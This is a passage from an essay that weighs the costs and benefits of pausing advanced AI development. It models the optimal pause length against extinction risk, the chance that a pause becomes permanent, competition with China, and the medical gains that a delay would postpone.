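Lifland thinks the estimate in the first row is slightly too low. Even so, Anthropic's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by about one in 20,000. Moving 100 people to alignment work might reduce the risk by that much without any delay. The deaths that such short pauses would cause are a weak objection to them, but the pauses also seem unlikely to give safety research much extra time.

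### How a pause could backfire

Longer pauses bring dangers that the timing models leave out, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Badly designed rules may keep safety staff busy with paperwork. An exemption for national security could push AI development into the military, with less public oversight, and enforcement could require a control apparatus that makes government more totalitarian.

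Waiting would also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI, such as help with making biological weapons. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time advanced AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, a doubling of the death rate to 5% a year would shorten the best wait for people now alive from 9.4 years to 4.3.

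#### Less careful developers

A pause that binds only careful developers may let a rival launch first. Suppose a year's delay cuts a careful developer's launch risk from 10% to 9%, but creates a 5% chance that a rival with a 30% risk launches first. The overall risk is then 10.05%, slightly higher than without the delay.

For this reason, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, with limits on China's access to advanced chips, and thinks they could do so without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook".

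The AI Futures Project accepts part of this objection. It thinks safety will take many years and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

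#### Hardware and algorithms

If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back their largest models, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends, leaving society no chance to adapt to the systems in between. This could easily happen because other research continues while training is delayed. One estimate is that a six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow both the development of new methods and the training of new models.

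#### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. The next table shows how likely that must be before the best pause in each case stops being worthwhile, if risk falls by 10% a year. It assumes that a permanent ban would leave people now alive with their usual 40 years, and that somebody who counts the whole future would consider it as bad as extinction.

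| Who counts | Starting risk | Best pause | Highest acceptable chance that it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, death rate rising from 0.76% | 50% | 15 years | 37% |
| People now alive, death rate rising from 0.76% | 10% | 3.5 years | under 1% |
| The whole future, no discounting | 50% | 38 years | 48% |
| The whole future, no discounting | 10% | 22 years | 7% |

If wolajacy is right that a pause would probably be permanent, launching now is better in all four cases. At a starting risk of 10%, a pause gains people now alive so little that even a small chance of permanence rules it out for them. At 50%, a pause can still be the right choice despite a serious danger that it becomes permanent.

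The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses its lead for safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's delay is close to this, though he notes that leads are only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere. But such a ban could also do the most to stop the work from moving to less careful countries, so reducing that danger makes a permanent pause more likely.

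A more limited deal might avoid some of this. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

Häggström thinks the burden of proof belongs on those who want to launch advanced AI. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. If people kept refusing, the pause would become permanent by their own choice. That answers the complaint that a ban would be imposed on them, but those who wanted to live longer would still lose as much from a permanent ban.

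### How soon AI would save lives

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress about a century of progress in biology and medicine into a decade or less. In September 2026 he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown would delay those cures. If AI could prevent every death, the extra year or two that Amodei mentions would lead to roughly 60 to 125 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay is justified only if it reduces the risk from launching AI by about 0.76 percentage points for one year, or about 1.5 for two.

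The record of AI-designed drugs is much more modest. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib treats a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial, with 71 patients, was too small and too short to show whether the drug extends lives.

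Insilico's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Fortune (2025) that he had 30 projects aimed at drugs that might treat both a disease and ageing. He said it would be a major milestone if an AI-discovered drug won approval for a disease and then reversed signs of ageing in a trial, but that no drug had yet done this. He didn't expect several dramatic miracles within ten years, although he has a commercial reason to be optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think AI-discovered drugs will account for 25% of sales of newly approved American drugs by 2040, as summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

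The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the same panel's health forecasts from June and July 2026. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 years today to 95 in 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow. Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and the experts expect 500,000 deaths from them in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Many doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high.

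A ten-year gain in life expectancy is far short of Bostrom's 1,400 years. The next table shows what a safe launch would have to achieve to make hurrying worthwhile for people now alive. It uses Bostrom's figure of 40 years of remaining life and assumes a constant death rate and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year. In the second row, death rates stay the same for ten years after launch and then fall to the level he assumes.

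| Effect of a safe launch on people now alive | Cutoff for now or never, ρ = 0 | Wait if p0 = 50%, ρ = 0 | Cutoff for now or never, ρ = 3% | Wait if p0 = 50%, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, starting at once | 97% | 9.4 years | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, after a ten-year lag | 96% | 9.4 years | 31% | 14.6 years |
| Ten extra years of life | 20% | 24 years | 9% | 26 years |

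The size of the medical gain matters far more than its speed. If AI adds only ten years of life, living people should wait until launch risk has fallen to about 4%, and they should wait nine years even if the risk starts at 10%. Most people alive today will be dead by 2100, so the experts' forecast implies a gain of less than ten years for the average living person. Someone who takes that forecast seriously has little medical reason to hurry, even if she gives no weight to future generations.

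A lag, by contrast, mainly affects when the deaths from a year's delay occur. If treatments arrive ten years after launch, the people lost to a one-year pause are those who die in the eleventh year. Today's population will be older then, and about 1.0% of it will die that year, compared with 0.76% now. Discounted at 3% a year, that 1.0% counts as about 0.75%, so the delay's discounted loss of life is almost the same as without a lag.

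This assumes that the pause pushes back the whole medical timetable. But some of the lag between advanced AI and new treatments comes from clinical trials, factories and health systems, which governments could work on during a pause. If a year-long pause were used to shorten a ten-year lag by six months, the treatments would arrive six months late instead of a year late.

The experts' other forecasts also weaken the case for speed. They expect growth in rich countries to reach 5% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, which is half the rate in Jones's main examples. In his second model, with γ at 2 and no medical gains, halving the growth rate lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 3.2%. The experts also expect average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 on a ten-point scale by 2040. If that reflects how good life will be, the quality ratio is barely above 1,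 below the 1.23 at which impatience begins to favour an earlier launch for people now alive. But people may judge their lives against those around them, so improvements that everyone shares might not raise their scores.

### Medical AI during a pause

A pause in building superintelligence need not stop companies from using AI to design drugs. In the experts' slow scenario, where AI remains an assistant, American life expectancy rises by six years, compared with 16 under rapid progress, and the fall in deaths from the three infectious diseases is 43% as large as under rapid progress. Some of these gains come from ordinary medical progress, but people would get them during a pause either way.

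If that share of roughly 40% held for medicine as a whole, people would lose only the other 60% of the benefit during a year's pause. Even on the generous assumption that advanced AI could otherwise prevent every death, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify the pause would fall from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.46. The share could be much smaller if ending ageing takes a system far more capable than today's, as many supporters of acceleration believe. A broad ban could reduce it further by restricting the chips and general-purpose models that drug companies use.
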